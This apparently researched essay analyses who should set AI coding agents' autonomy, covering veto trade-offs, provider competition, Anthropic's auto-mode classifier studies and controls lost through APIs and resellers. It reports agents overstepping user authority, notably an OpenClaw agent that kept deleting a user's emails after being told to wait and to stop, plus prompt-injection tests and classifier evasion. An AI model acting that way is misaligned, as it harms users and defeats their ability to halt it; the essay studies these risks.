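A veto also stops some good acts. When V* = +1, a single provider allows the act with probability 0.84. Users who can try five independent providers almost always find one that agrees. But sometimes several parties must agree, such as a model's provider, a cloud platform that resells the model and the customer's own administrator. If each of these three has a veto and decides independently, the good act goes ahead only 60% of the time.

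| Who has to agree | Harmful act (V* = −1) goes ahead | Good act (V* = +1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One provider | 16% | 84% |
| Any one of five providers | 58% | over 99.9% |
| All three of three parties | 0.4% | 60% |

Sah and Stiglitz (1985) studied this trade-off in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* by comparing two ways of organising people who screen projects and sometimes make mistakes. In a "polyarchy", a project that one firm rejects goes to another, which may accept it. In a "hierarchy", a project needs approval from a lower bureau and then a higher one. Free switching among AI providers resembles the polyarchy, and stacked vetoes resemble the hierarchy.

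In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), two screens that each accept a project with probability p together accept it with probability p(2 − p) in a polyarchy and p² in a hierarchy. The polyarchy therefore accepts more good projects and more bad ones. The gap is 2p(1 − p), which is largest when p is near 1/2 and zero when the screens make no mistakes.

Which arrangement does better depends on what people ask for. Suppose that a fraction α of requests are good and worth z₁ each, while the rest are bad and cost z₂ each. If a screen accepts good requests with probability p₁ and bad ones with probability p₂, the polyarchy does better when

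α z₁ p₁(1 − p₁) > (1 − α) z₂ p₂(1 − p₂).

For acts worth +1 and −1, p₁ is 0.84 and p₂ is 0.16, so the terms in p are equal on both sides. Free switching is then better whenever more than half of the requests are good, which is surely true of requests to coding agents. Surprisingly, the case for switching is stronger when the bad acts are worse. An act at −3 does three times the harm of one at −1, but each screen accepts it less than a hundredth as often. Bad requests of that kind would have to outnumber good ones by about 33 to 1 before two stacked vetoes did better than two providers side by side.

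That result depends heavily on the assumption that errors are the same size for every act. Armstrong gives a reason to doubt this. People have little experience of extreme disasters, so they have to rely on models, and different models lead to very different conclusions. If errors grow with the stakes, providers will wrongly allow the worst acts much more often than the calculation implies, and a second veto on those acts may be justified. This supports narrow vetoes on a few dangerous activities, such as the mass destruction of data, rather than a chain of approvals for everything an agent does.

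### When a default is wrong

When a provider caps an agent's autonomy, the user's judgement remains one of the two approvals needed, but a permissive default removes that judgement for anyone who never thinks about the setting.

Suppose that 700,000 of the million users keep the default setting and the other 300,000 choose for themselves. The act again has V* = −3, and one provider serves everybody. If the provider judges the act correctly and sets a cautious default, about 405 of the users who choose for themselves go ahead by mistake, and nobody else does. If it misjudges the act and sets a permissive default, all 700,000 users who keep the default go ahead as well.

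The provider makes that mistake with probability 0.00135, the same as any one user. On average, the default therefore leads to about 1,350 harmful acts, the same number as if all million users had decided for themselves. The actual number is usually less than a third of that average, but very occasionally it is more than 500 times the average. A mistaken cap is much less damaging than a mistaken default, because it lets through only the 1,350 or so users who also misjudged the act.

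A provider with smaller errors than its users would lower the average error. A provider can also limit the damage from a bad default by introducing changes in stages. Anthropic, for example, gave its Enterprise customers extra time before auto mode reached them. A provider can also reverse a default for everyone as quickly as it introduced it, though this doesn't undo harm already done.

### When providers make the same mistake

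The calculation treats the five providers' errors as independent, but the providers hire from the same pool of researchers, read the same studies and watch one another's products. If half of the variance in each provider's error comes from a source they all share, the correlation between any two providers' errors is 0.5, and the chance that at least one of the five allows the act at −1 falls from 58% to about 41%. If they shared every error, the chance would be 16%, the same as with a single provider.

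Shared errors therefore reduce the curse, but they also remove much of the benefit of being able to try another provider. When the providers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, all five refuse a good act at +1 about 1 time in 67, compared with 1 in 10,000 when errors are independent.

Leading commercial models refused Hugging Face's requests after its break-in, as one would expect if providers make similar mistakes about security work. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reports that OpenAI later brought the company into its trusted access programme. This corrected the mistake for only one customer, and only after the emergency.

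Providers now rely on AI models for some of their judgements, as with the classifier behind auto mode, and there is direct evidence that models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models from different companies. As models improve, the providers' vetoes may therefore become less independent.

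Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which applicants try several firms, much as a user might try several providers. Each firm used a language model to rank the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently, about 0.3% would get no interview. When each firm picked its model at random, about 20% got none.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs of the same thing between an OpenAI model and several of Anthropic's. All of them got six of 46 difficult science questions wrong, and when they gave the same wrong answer, they tended to be confident in it. The sample was tiny, and one of the comparisons was not statistically significant. Both studies tested answers to questions with known solutions. Deciding whether a company should allow a kind of agent takes a different sort of judgement, and people still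 do much of the judging, so the true correlation between providers is unknown.

### The most permissive firm

Providers also differ in how much risk they will accept. Sah and Stiglitz distinguish between how readily a screen accepts projects of any kind, which they call slackness, and how well it tells good projects from bad. Two providers could judge risk equally well and still set very different limits because one is slacker.

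Suppose four of the five providers are strict and allow an act only if they estimate its value above +1, while the fifth is slack and allows anything it estimates above −1. For an act at V* = −1, the slack provider says yes half the time, and the chance that at least one of the five does is 54%. The strict firms' caution has almost no effect on whether the act happens, because the chance would be 50% with the slack firm alone.

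Each strict firm still turns away half of all good acts at +1, while the slack firm accepts about 98%. A customer with an ordinary, useful job for an agent therefore has a good reason to prefer the slack firm, even with no wish to do anything dangerous.

After the Hugging Face case, AsiaOne reported fears that American safeguards would push customers towards less restricted Chinese models. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, agreed that the safeguards were giving competitors an opening, but said providers should replace blanket refusals with controlled access for particular users rather than simply remove the safeguards.

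### Competition for customers

If strictness loses customers, firms' limits may drift towards those of the least strict firm. Economists and philosophers have mostly studied this problem in the race to build more powerful AI, not in the choice of permission settings. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues, is an early example. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains it, each firm can improve its chance of winning by cutting back on safety, which encourages its rivals to do the same.

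*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a bleaker result. Two firms compete for a prize worth V, and deploying first costs I. The system is safe with probability π, and if it isn't, both firms suffer a loss D whichever of them deployed it. In the extreme case where the winner takes the whole prize, the payoffs are

Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D.

A firm prefers to lead when deploying gives it a larger payoff than letting its rival deploy. The disaster term is the same in both payoffs and cancels, so each firm deploys as soon as the prize V exceeds I/π, regardless of the size of the disaster. For example, with I = 8, π = 0.8 and D = 100, a firm will deploy once the prize exceeds 10, although deployment has a positive expected value only above 35. A firm that thinks its rival is more dangerous has even less reason to wait. If it puts the rival's chance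 of a safe system at 0.7, it would rather deploy than let the rival do so, even for no prize.

Few decisions about coding agents are so extreme, because many firms can sell agents at once and most mistakes don't ruin everybody. But the cancellation also applies to any request that a rival would accept. If the customer will go to that rival, the harm happens either way, and the first provider's refusal changes only who gets the fee.

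The conclusion that danger doesn't deter firms depends on a single prize and a rival who will go ahead regardless. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) instead models two firms that stay in business and can respond to each other over time. In this model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and a firm that gets too far ahead of it risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Under the arrangement the paper calls pacing, the leading firm gets ahead of safety research by a chosen distance, then pauses until either the research or its rival catches up.

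*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises work by Fudenberg and Koh on the same kind of contest. In their model, firms race endlessly when risk is low but not when it is high, and hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. For agents, this is mildly encouraging about the worst acts but discouraging about small, everyday harms. The model also suggests that firms could restrain each other more easily over permission settings than over secret research, since anyone can install a rival's product and see what it allows.

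In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants based their choices partly on what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Their attitudes to risk did not fully explain the results. Companies have lawyers and reputations, so they may behave differently from participants in an experiment, but the finding gives some reason to watch the firms that are losing ground.

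Large AI companies acknowledge the problem in their own policies. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

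Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. It replaced that policy in February 2026. Its main justification, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, was that the danger depends on what all the leading developers do. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the new policy's warning that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers "with the weakest protections would set the pace". Both companies' policies concern catastrophic risks from new models, not permission prompts, but they show that two of the firms that would hold a veto expect their own limits to depend partly on their rivals'.

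Competition can also have the opposite effect. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that supplies several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot. When the chatbot makes a mistake, the agency loses reputation or is fined. An agency that makes its chatbot safer reduces these losses and takes business from the others, so competing agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximize their joint profits. The provider may invest too little, because it doesn't receive the full benefit of its spending.

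Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, and in the model safety matters to a business only when accidents harm that business. A business has good reason to pay for an agent that won't delete its files, so providers have good reason to compete to offer one. But an agent that publishes an attack on a stranger may not harm its user at all. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the general point that firms have less incentive to prevent harms that are spread out, delayed or hard to trace. Competition is therefore likely to produce agents that are more careful with their owners' property than with other people's.

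The effect of such a drift again depends on leakage. Suppose competition leads all five providers to allow any act whose value they estimate to be above −1, instead of above zero. If no users can get around the caps, the chance that somebody carries out the act at −3 rises from 0.7% to 11%. If 1,000 users already get around them, the chance rises only from 74% to 77%, because most of the protection was lost before the providers relaxed their limits. The average number of harmful acts, however, rises from about 10 to about 148.

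## Whether providers judge risk better than users

Moving a decision from users to providers prevents more harm if providers make smaller errors than users. In the earlier example with five providers, halving their errors cut the chance that at least one would allow a harmful act from 58% to 11%. The most direct evidence on whether real providers have this advantage comes from Anthropic, which compared people with auto mode's classifier before changing Claude Code's default.

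### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

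The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which gives the full breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers and the classifier had both needed to approve each command, they would have stopped 943, six more than the classifier alone, so a person checking prompts in this way would add very little. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but 5% of those it missed, perhaps because some dangerous commands were harder for anyone to recognise.

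The testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes more generally that each unnecessary prompt uses up attention that users will need for a dangerous one, so a system that prompts more often can be less safe. But fatigue explains only part of the result, since the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even at the start.

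The testers had no project of their own to lose, so they had less reason to read the prompts than a developer guarding a live database. But survey evidence suggests that caring about a project doesn't always make people read them. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one kind of action without a close look. For six of the seven kinds of action, developers working on safety-critical systems reported approving without a close look more often than others did. These findings rely on volunteers' descriptions of their own habits.

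Anthropic was also testing its own product, using dangerous commands that it chose and doesn't list in its article, so the classifier's rules may have already covered those kinds of commands. Even so, developers working on their own projects would match the classifier only if they caught dangerous commands more than six times as often as the testers did.

The rate of false alarms matters too, because a reviewer that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. Anthropic doesn't report that rate for this study, but in March it found that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from its own staff. Ordinary users refuse about 3% of prompts. These figures come from different people and situations, but they suggest that the classifier is better than users at telling safe commands from dangerous ones, not just stricter.

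### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was higher in manually approved sessions at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

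This is weaker evidence than the tester study, because the flagged sessions weren't a random sample. Suppose each mode had the same number of sessions and 24 sessions in each caused serious harm, but Anthropic's systems flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones. The rate of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode, even though the modes were equally safe. Anthropic's article doesn't give the number of flagged sessions in each mode.

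Users had also chosen their mode, since auto mode wasn't yet the default. Some, like Chad Kunsman at Gusto, switch out of auto mode for their most sensitive work, which would put more of the dangerous jobs in the manual group. But auto mode sessions may have been longer, giving the agent more chances to do harm in each one.

The grading could also favour auto mode. Kim and colleagues found that a language model grading another's answers tends to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marks as correct the mistakes it would make too. Anthropic doesn't name the grading model. If it was a version of Claude, it may have missed some of the same harmful actions as the Claude-based classifier.

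Anthropic's examples of severe harm, such as leaking a company's entire source code, all involve harm to the user's own organisation. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about harm to outsiders, the kind that matters for the unilateralist's curse.

### Independent evidence

No independent group appears to have repeated the tester study. The developer Simon Willison (2026) agreed with its main conclusion that auto mode is safer than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he noted that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resisting instructions planted by attackers. Outside researchers have found attacks that get past auto mode in tests that Anthropic commissioned and used to strengthen the classifier. Willison (2026) reported later that month that outside researchers had also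 found such attacks after the new default took effect.

The nearest independent comparison involved everyday tasks. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of those seven actions.

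For another group, a model reviewed each action first and referred the doubtful ones to the person. It referred all seven unrequested actions, along with three that the task required. People still approved the unrequested actions 46% of the time, so much of the benefit of the model's review was lost. Claude Code's auto mode, by contrast, normally blocks a suspicious action without asking the user.

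Yan's participants did far better than Anthropic's testers, although they too had nothing real to lose. Their prompts, at most 18, were in plain language and concerned familiar things like money and messages. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but the results suggest that fewer, clearer prompts could narrow the gap between people and classifiers.

More information would help automatic reviewers too. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same clean-up command can delete temporary files in one project and source code in another, so its text may not reveal its effect. The researchers ran auto mode on 682 risky coding tasks, but used other companies' models for both the agent and the classifier, so their results can't confirm or refute Anthropic's 89% figure. The agent did harm in 14.8% of tasks, compared with 19.7% in a separate set-up with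 no approval step. It did harm in 10.0% when they replaced the classifier with a reviewer that first saw what each command did in an isolated copy of the project.

### Judging a command and judging a job

The classifier is better at detecting whether a command is dangerous than at determining whether the user wants it. In March, Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user intended, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" some work as permission to overwrite a colleague's changes.

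*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an early version of auto mode on 128 requests with a clear aim but vague limits. Auto mode failed to stop 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Some of these actions never reached the classifier, because auto mode lets an agent edit files inside the project freely, but the classifier also missed 70% of those it did review. Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. The result does show how much the classifier depends on clear instructions from the user.

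None of these studies measures the broader judgement of whether an agent should have this much freedom for a particular job. That judgement includes whether to let the agent work all night, whether to give it a way to publish, and whether anyone will check the result. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that a series of permitted actions can add up to something forbidden, so approving commands one at a time can't replace that judgement.

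Providers probably judge the risk of individual commands better than users do. A provider can test its classifier on thousands of examples, and fatigue doesn't affect the classifier. Users know local facts, such as whether a database named "test" holds real customer records, but the provider can supply some of these facts to the classifier. Anthropic's classifier now receives information on whether a project has unsaved changes before it evaluates a command that could discard them.

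Providers and users share knowledge about the job as a whole more evenly. The provider has seen many customers' agents fail, and the user knows how much harm a mistake would do. In Vorwerck's article, Kai Zhou, an engineer at Nuro, uses auto mode for all coding. But when Claude reviews a colleague's code on Zhou's behalf, Zhou switches modes and checks each review before it goes out. Providers can misjudge jobs too, as OpenAI did with the evaluation in which its agents broke into Hugging Face.

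Anthropic leaves part of this decision to users. It recommends that they review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves, even though its study found that people review commands poorly. The recommendation is consistent with that finding if a developer who picks out a few important changes reads them more carefully than someone clicking through hundreds of prompts.

Users may have the relevant knowledge but not apply it. Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 kinds of work, from writing tests to security. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in their answers, while differences between kinds of work explained 2%. If developers mainly matched autonomy to the risks of each kind of work, the kind of work would probably explain more of the variation. Much of the remaining 70% could still reflect sensible adjustments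 that vary from person to person. But developers who gave agents more autonomy were no more likely to use safeguards, and they often approved actions less carefully.

Yan also tried letting people set their own limits in advance. The 35 participants in this group wrote rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, and in 81% of the rules they chose to have the assistant ask each time. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions it asked about and blocked only about 40% of all unrequested actions, a smaller share than people who had no rules. Yan recruited extra people for this group after the initial random assignment, so the comparison is not a clean experiment, but most participants clearly preferred to put the decision off.

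This evidence compares people with a machine, so it doesn't directly show whether a provider judges risk better than its customers. Before auto mode existed, Zhou had started building a similar reviewer for Nuro that sent each action to a small model, approved the routine ones and referred sensitive ones to a person. A company can therefore use a classifier to read commands and still decide for itself what the classifier should allow. Many products make this unnecessarily hard. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that they tended to offer AI guardrails as the only alternative to constant prompts, and that users couldn't always control those guardrails.

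### When everyone relies on the same judge

A more accurate way of judging can still make the overall result worse if everyone uses it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved this with a model of two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked person still available.

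Suppose two firms hire in turn from three candidates, only one of whom is good. A firm's own ranking puts the good candidate first 57% of the time, and an algorithm does so 61% of the time. Under one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's ranking models, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does. But if both use it, they both miss the good candidate 12.3% of the time, compared with 11.6% if they both use their own rankings. This is because when the algorithm is wrong, the second firm relies on the same faulty ranking, whereas a separate ranking would give it another chance to find the good candidate.

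The effect disappears in this example once the algorithm puts the good candidate first about 62% of the time. The classifier's advantage over the testers was far larger than that. Hiring also differs from approving commands because two firms can't hire the same person, while a thousand developers can run the same command. The theorem is therefore a reason not to judge a shared system only by its accuracy in a single case, but it isn't a reason to expect auto mode to do more harm than manual approval.

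Shared errors change how harm is spread. Suppose agents in a thousand sessions attempt the same dangerous command because of a fault in a popular software package. At the study's rates, about 864 people would approve it. If the classifier's errors were independent across sessions, it would let through about 110. If it gave the same result every time, it would have an 89% chance of blocking all thousand and an 11% chance of allowing them all.

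The average is the same in both of the classifier's cases. When a single occurrence of an act is enough to cause the harm, a shared verdict is much safer, because it keeps the risk at 11%, while independent errors would make the act almost certain. The drawback is that a shared verdict occasionally fails for everyone at once, and there may then be too few engineers to repair the damage. In practice the classifier should fall between these extremes, since it also considers what each user asked for.

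Hedden and Raghavan (2026) view shared systems more favourably in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, pointing out that faults may be easier to find and correct when a single algorithm makes all the decisions. They also reject the common complaint that a shared hiring algorithm shuts more people out of work, because the number of jobs stays the same whoever gets them. That defence doesn't apply to AI agents, since the number of permissions isn't fixed. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that if each firm took everyone above a set score, more people would be accepted somewhere under a variety of algorithms.

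They find more force in the objection that a single algorithm wastes the information that several different ones could provide. Combining many algorithms into one could solve this, though they doubt whether it is practical. It would also help only if the algorithms made different mistakes. For N forecasts whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent forecasts that would be equally informative is roughly

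N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of about 0.68 between agents running on the same model, so ten of them are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Using models from different companies may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. At that level, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

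Those models are now old, and some may have seen the answers in training. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) adds that two models can fail on the same questions because those questions are hard, without either model having influenced the other. The cause matters for explaining the overlap, but it matters less to someone who wants a second opinion, because a second reviewer adds little if it misses the same dangerous commands as the first.

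### Longer runs and the cost of failure

Providers also have commercial reasons to judge long agent runs favourably, because they sell usage. In the same article as the safety tests, Anthropic says that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans submit about 25% more code changes, and that auto mode makes models built for long jobs more practical. Anthropic also stopped charging most subscribers for the computing that the classifier uses, which removes a reason to avoid a safety feature but also a reason to avoid longer runs.

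The threat of lawsuits and lost reputation gives providers the opposite incentive. If a user approves a destructive command at a prompt, the provider can point to that approval, but it has a weaker excuse if its classifier let the command through in a mode that it had made the default and promoted as safer. Taking over the review therefore probably increases the provider's exposure, although contracts and courts will affect who pays. Kunsman, in Vorwerck's article, still puts the responsibility on the user, and Anthropic warns that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk.

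The more of the harm the provider has to pay for, the more this exposure corrects its judgement. Suppose a longer run earns the provider $1 and causes an average of $5 of harm to other people. The provider gains from allowing it unless lawsuits, refunds and lost customers cost it an average of at least $1, a fifth of the harm. A large company whose source code leaks may sue or switch providers, but a volunteer who loses an hour to a bad code contribution will probably do neither. The threat of lawsuits, like competition, therefore does little to prevent small harms to strangers.

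Reputation also gives a provider some reason to be candid. In March, Anthropic published the classifier's 17% miss rate and acknowledged that auto mode could be a step backwards for careful reviewers. By August, it was comparing auto mode with typical users instead. That comparison is reasonable for choosing a default, since most people aren't careful reviewers, but it also makes the product look best.

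A commercial bias of this kind is harder to correct than ordinary error, because other providers, and users who want a job finished by morning, have much the same interest in longer runs. The earlier calculation gave a 2.5% chance that a given user and a given provider would both wrongly approve an act worth −1 if neither was biased. If each overrates such acts by one unit, the chance rises to 25%.

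## What escapes through APIs, other companies' software and resellers

A provider's judgement, biased or not, affects only the agents that its controls reach, and fewer controls remain the further a user is from the provider's own app. Permission prompts and auto mode are features of Claude Code, which developers don't have to use when they call Claude from their own software. Filters on the provider's servers can also reach those developers' agents, because every request to a hosted model passes through those servers.

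### A developer who writes the harness

When a developer uses the API, their software sends the model a request and a list of tools. The model replies with text or a proposed action, such as deleting a file. The developer's code, called the harness, then carries out the action, asks a person first or refuses, depending on how the developer wrote it.

The provider has no control over the approval step. Its servers finish their work before any approval would happen, and it gets no reliable record of whether a person approved the action. In its February study, Anthropic therefore had to estimate from the actions themselves how often a human was involved. The provider can still train the model to refuse, screen requests as they arrive, and suspend the account. It can do all this without the developer's cooperation, but these measures don't require a person to approve a "delete" command before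 it runs.

Tests that Anthropic commissioned suggest how much protection comes from the model and how much from the software around it. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, planted malicious instructions in material that coding agents would read, trying each of 72 scenarios ten times. In bypass mode, where the model had little but its own training to protect it, Anthropic reports that 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against its latest models. In auto mode, none did. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% succeeded in full-access mode and 5.83% with auto-review. So a developer who builds an agent without such software safeguards probably gives up little of this protection with Anthropic's latest models and a lot with GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks were originally tuned against an older Claude model, which if anything should have favoured OpenAI, though OpenAI has since updated auto-review.

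Staying within the user's instructions takes more than resisting attackers. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes a benchmark in which researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon ran four models in three harnesses that developers can build on. The 286 tasks involved ordinary activities such as travel, shopping and office work, and each gave the agent a chance to do something the user hadn't authorised. Agents did so in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model, harness and settings to 26.6% for the worst. Agents that completed more of the tasks were no better at staying within their authority.

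The researchers built the tasks around situations known to lead agents to overstep, so these rates are probably higher than in everyday use. But they show that a provider's training alone is not enough to keep an agent within its limits when someone else writes the harness.

### The agent that kept deleting

OpenClaw is a popular open-source harness that lets people run an agent continuously. On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected it to her email. She asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and told it not to act until she said so. The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

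Her real inbox was much larger, and the instruction to wait seems to have dropped out of the model's working memory as the agent processed the messages. The agent began deleting them. Yue told it to stop, but it carried on, and she couldn't halt it from her phone, so she had to run to the computer where it was working. SmarterArticles reports that when she later asked whether it remembered her instruction, it answered, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it, you're right to be upset."

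Yue called it a rookie mistake. Her limit was weak because it apparently existed only as a sentence in the conversation. In Claude Code, the software applies an "ask" rule before the command runs, regardless of what remains in the model's context. A harness can offer the same protection, but its developers and the person who configures it decide whether it does, and the company that supplied the model has no say.

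The loss fell on Yue alone, but an agent with the same access could have started sending messages to other people.

### Third-party agents on subscriptions

Providers have restricted OpenClaw since then, though mostly not because of cases like Yue's. Google was the first, in February, to cut off people who had connected OpenClaw to Antigravity, its coding product, through their subscriptions. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that they included customers on Google's $250-a-month plan and that many saw a warning that their Google account had been disabled. According to VentureBeat, Google DeepMind said it had cut off access only to Antigravity. Google later promised clear steps for restoring accounts but kept the ban.

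In early April, Anthropic stopped letting people use Claude subscriptions to run OpenClaw and similar tools. Anthropic's Boris Cherny, quoted in Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026), said subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". An agent that runs all day uses far more computing than a person typing questions, and a $20 subscription had covered both. People could still run OpenClaw on the same Claude models if they paid for their usage.

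OpenAI made the opposite choice. It had hired OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, and The Next Web reported that it opened ChatGPT subscriptions to OpenClaw.

In May, Anthropic softened its position by announcing that outside agents could return to paid plans with a separate monthly credit. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) said many users reacted badly to the change, and Anthropic paused it on 15 June. According to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*, third-party apps still draw on a subscriber's ordinary limits, and since October the Max, Ultra and Team plans have also included some API credit. Yet Anthropic forbids outside developers from offering a Claude login in their applications or sending their users' requests through subscription accounts. These statements leave it unclear which outside agents a subscriber may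 use.

Anthropic's restriction raised the price of an unsupervised agent without limiting what the agent could do. A higher price reduces the number of people who run one, and probably discourages casual users most. But users could pay to keep the same model, harness and settings, or move to OpenAI. In the earlier calculation, the most permissive firm has so much influence because users can switch providers freely in this way.

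### Cloud platforms

Many companies get access to a model through a cloud platform instead of buying it from the firm that made it. Claude Code's settings are available there too, but sometimes arrive late. Auto mode reached these platforms more than two months after its launch. Until then, as gentic.news pointed out, their customers had to approve every action by hand or use bypass mode. The delay may have pushed some of them towards bypass mode, the setting with the least supervision.

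That gap has closed, and Anthropic now offers auto mode on every platform. In September, a developer's test, Classmethod's *Trying auto mode with Claude Code via Amazon Bedrock*, still found that auto mode appeared with only some models. A bank that writes its own agent on Bedrock gets neither auto mode nor a permission prompt unless it builds one.

Controls that providers apply on the server carry over better. OpenAI has extended Daybreak to Bedrock, where approved customers use separately named versions of its models. Organisations that call GPT-6 Cyber through OpenAI's own API must use an approved network address.

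OpenAI has also set a default on its servers. With earlier models, an approved customer whose API request didn't mention Daybreak got the loosest safeguards available to them. Since GPT-6.1 Terra, the same request gets the standard safeguards, and the customer has to ask for looser ones each time. Because the default is on the server, it applies even to developers who write their own harness, whom an app setting couldn't reach. However, it only governs what the model will help with and doesn't affect whether anyone is watching the agent.

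Providers see least when they have agreed to keep no record of a customer's requests, which is called zero data retention. A filter can still block a request as it arrives, but investigators can't later read what an agent did over several weeks. Some customers have good reasons to want no records kept, such as protecting patients' privacy. OpenAI's Daybreak approval doesn't include zero data retention, and a customer who has it must set up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing before using GPT-6 Cyber.

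### Partners and bans on resale

Some companies build a provider's model into products for their own customers. The provider knows these companies but may know very little about the products' users, who decide how much to delegate.

Anthropic closes part of this gap for Claude Code. A business may install Claude Code in its own product, for example on rented computers where agents work, but may not modify it. Each user must sign in with their own account or key, and the business may not pay for or resell their usage. Anthropic, or the cloud platform that supplies the model, therefore keeps a direct relationship with every user and can cut off one without cutting off the rest. These conditions protect sign-in and billing but don't specify how much autonomy the agent should start with.

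A business that builds its own product on the API has more freedom. It uses its own key, so the provider deals with one customer, however many people use the product.

OpenAI is much stricter about its cybersecurity models. It forbids approved Daybreak customers to resell their access, pass on other people's requests or build the access into anything that outsiders use. A security firm may test a client's systems if the client has authorised it, but may not give the client access to the model. Buying a large contract doesn't guarantee approval. OpenAI refers companies with products for outside customers to a separate Daybreak Partner Program.

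Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models*, names SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks among the early users of Daybreak. Both sell security products to thousands of organisations, so if a partnership let them build OpenAI's models into those products, the models would reach many more organisations. OpenAI would also hand part of its decision to the partner, which would choose the product's settings and know the customers. Ticong advises firms that run security for other companies to write down which systems the model may test and who can authorise advanced actions, and to keep records of what the model did. A careful partner could check this use better than OpenAI, since it knows whose network it is testing.

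Everything described so far depends on the company in the middle keeping its word. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting a model while people use it, based on what four large vendors offer. Fifteen already exist in commercial products, but they hold up only if the deployer (the company that runs the model for others) cooperates and the user has low or moderate skill. None was adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. The ratings are mostly Ansari's own judgement, though a second rater who checked seven of them gave the same score to five.

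### Resale without permission

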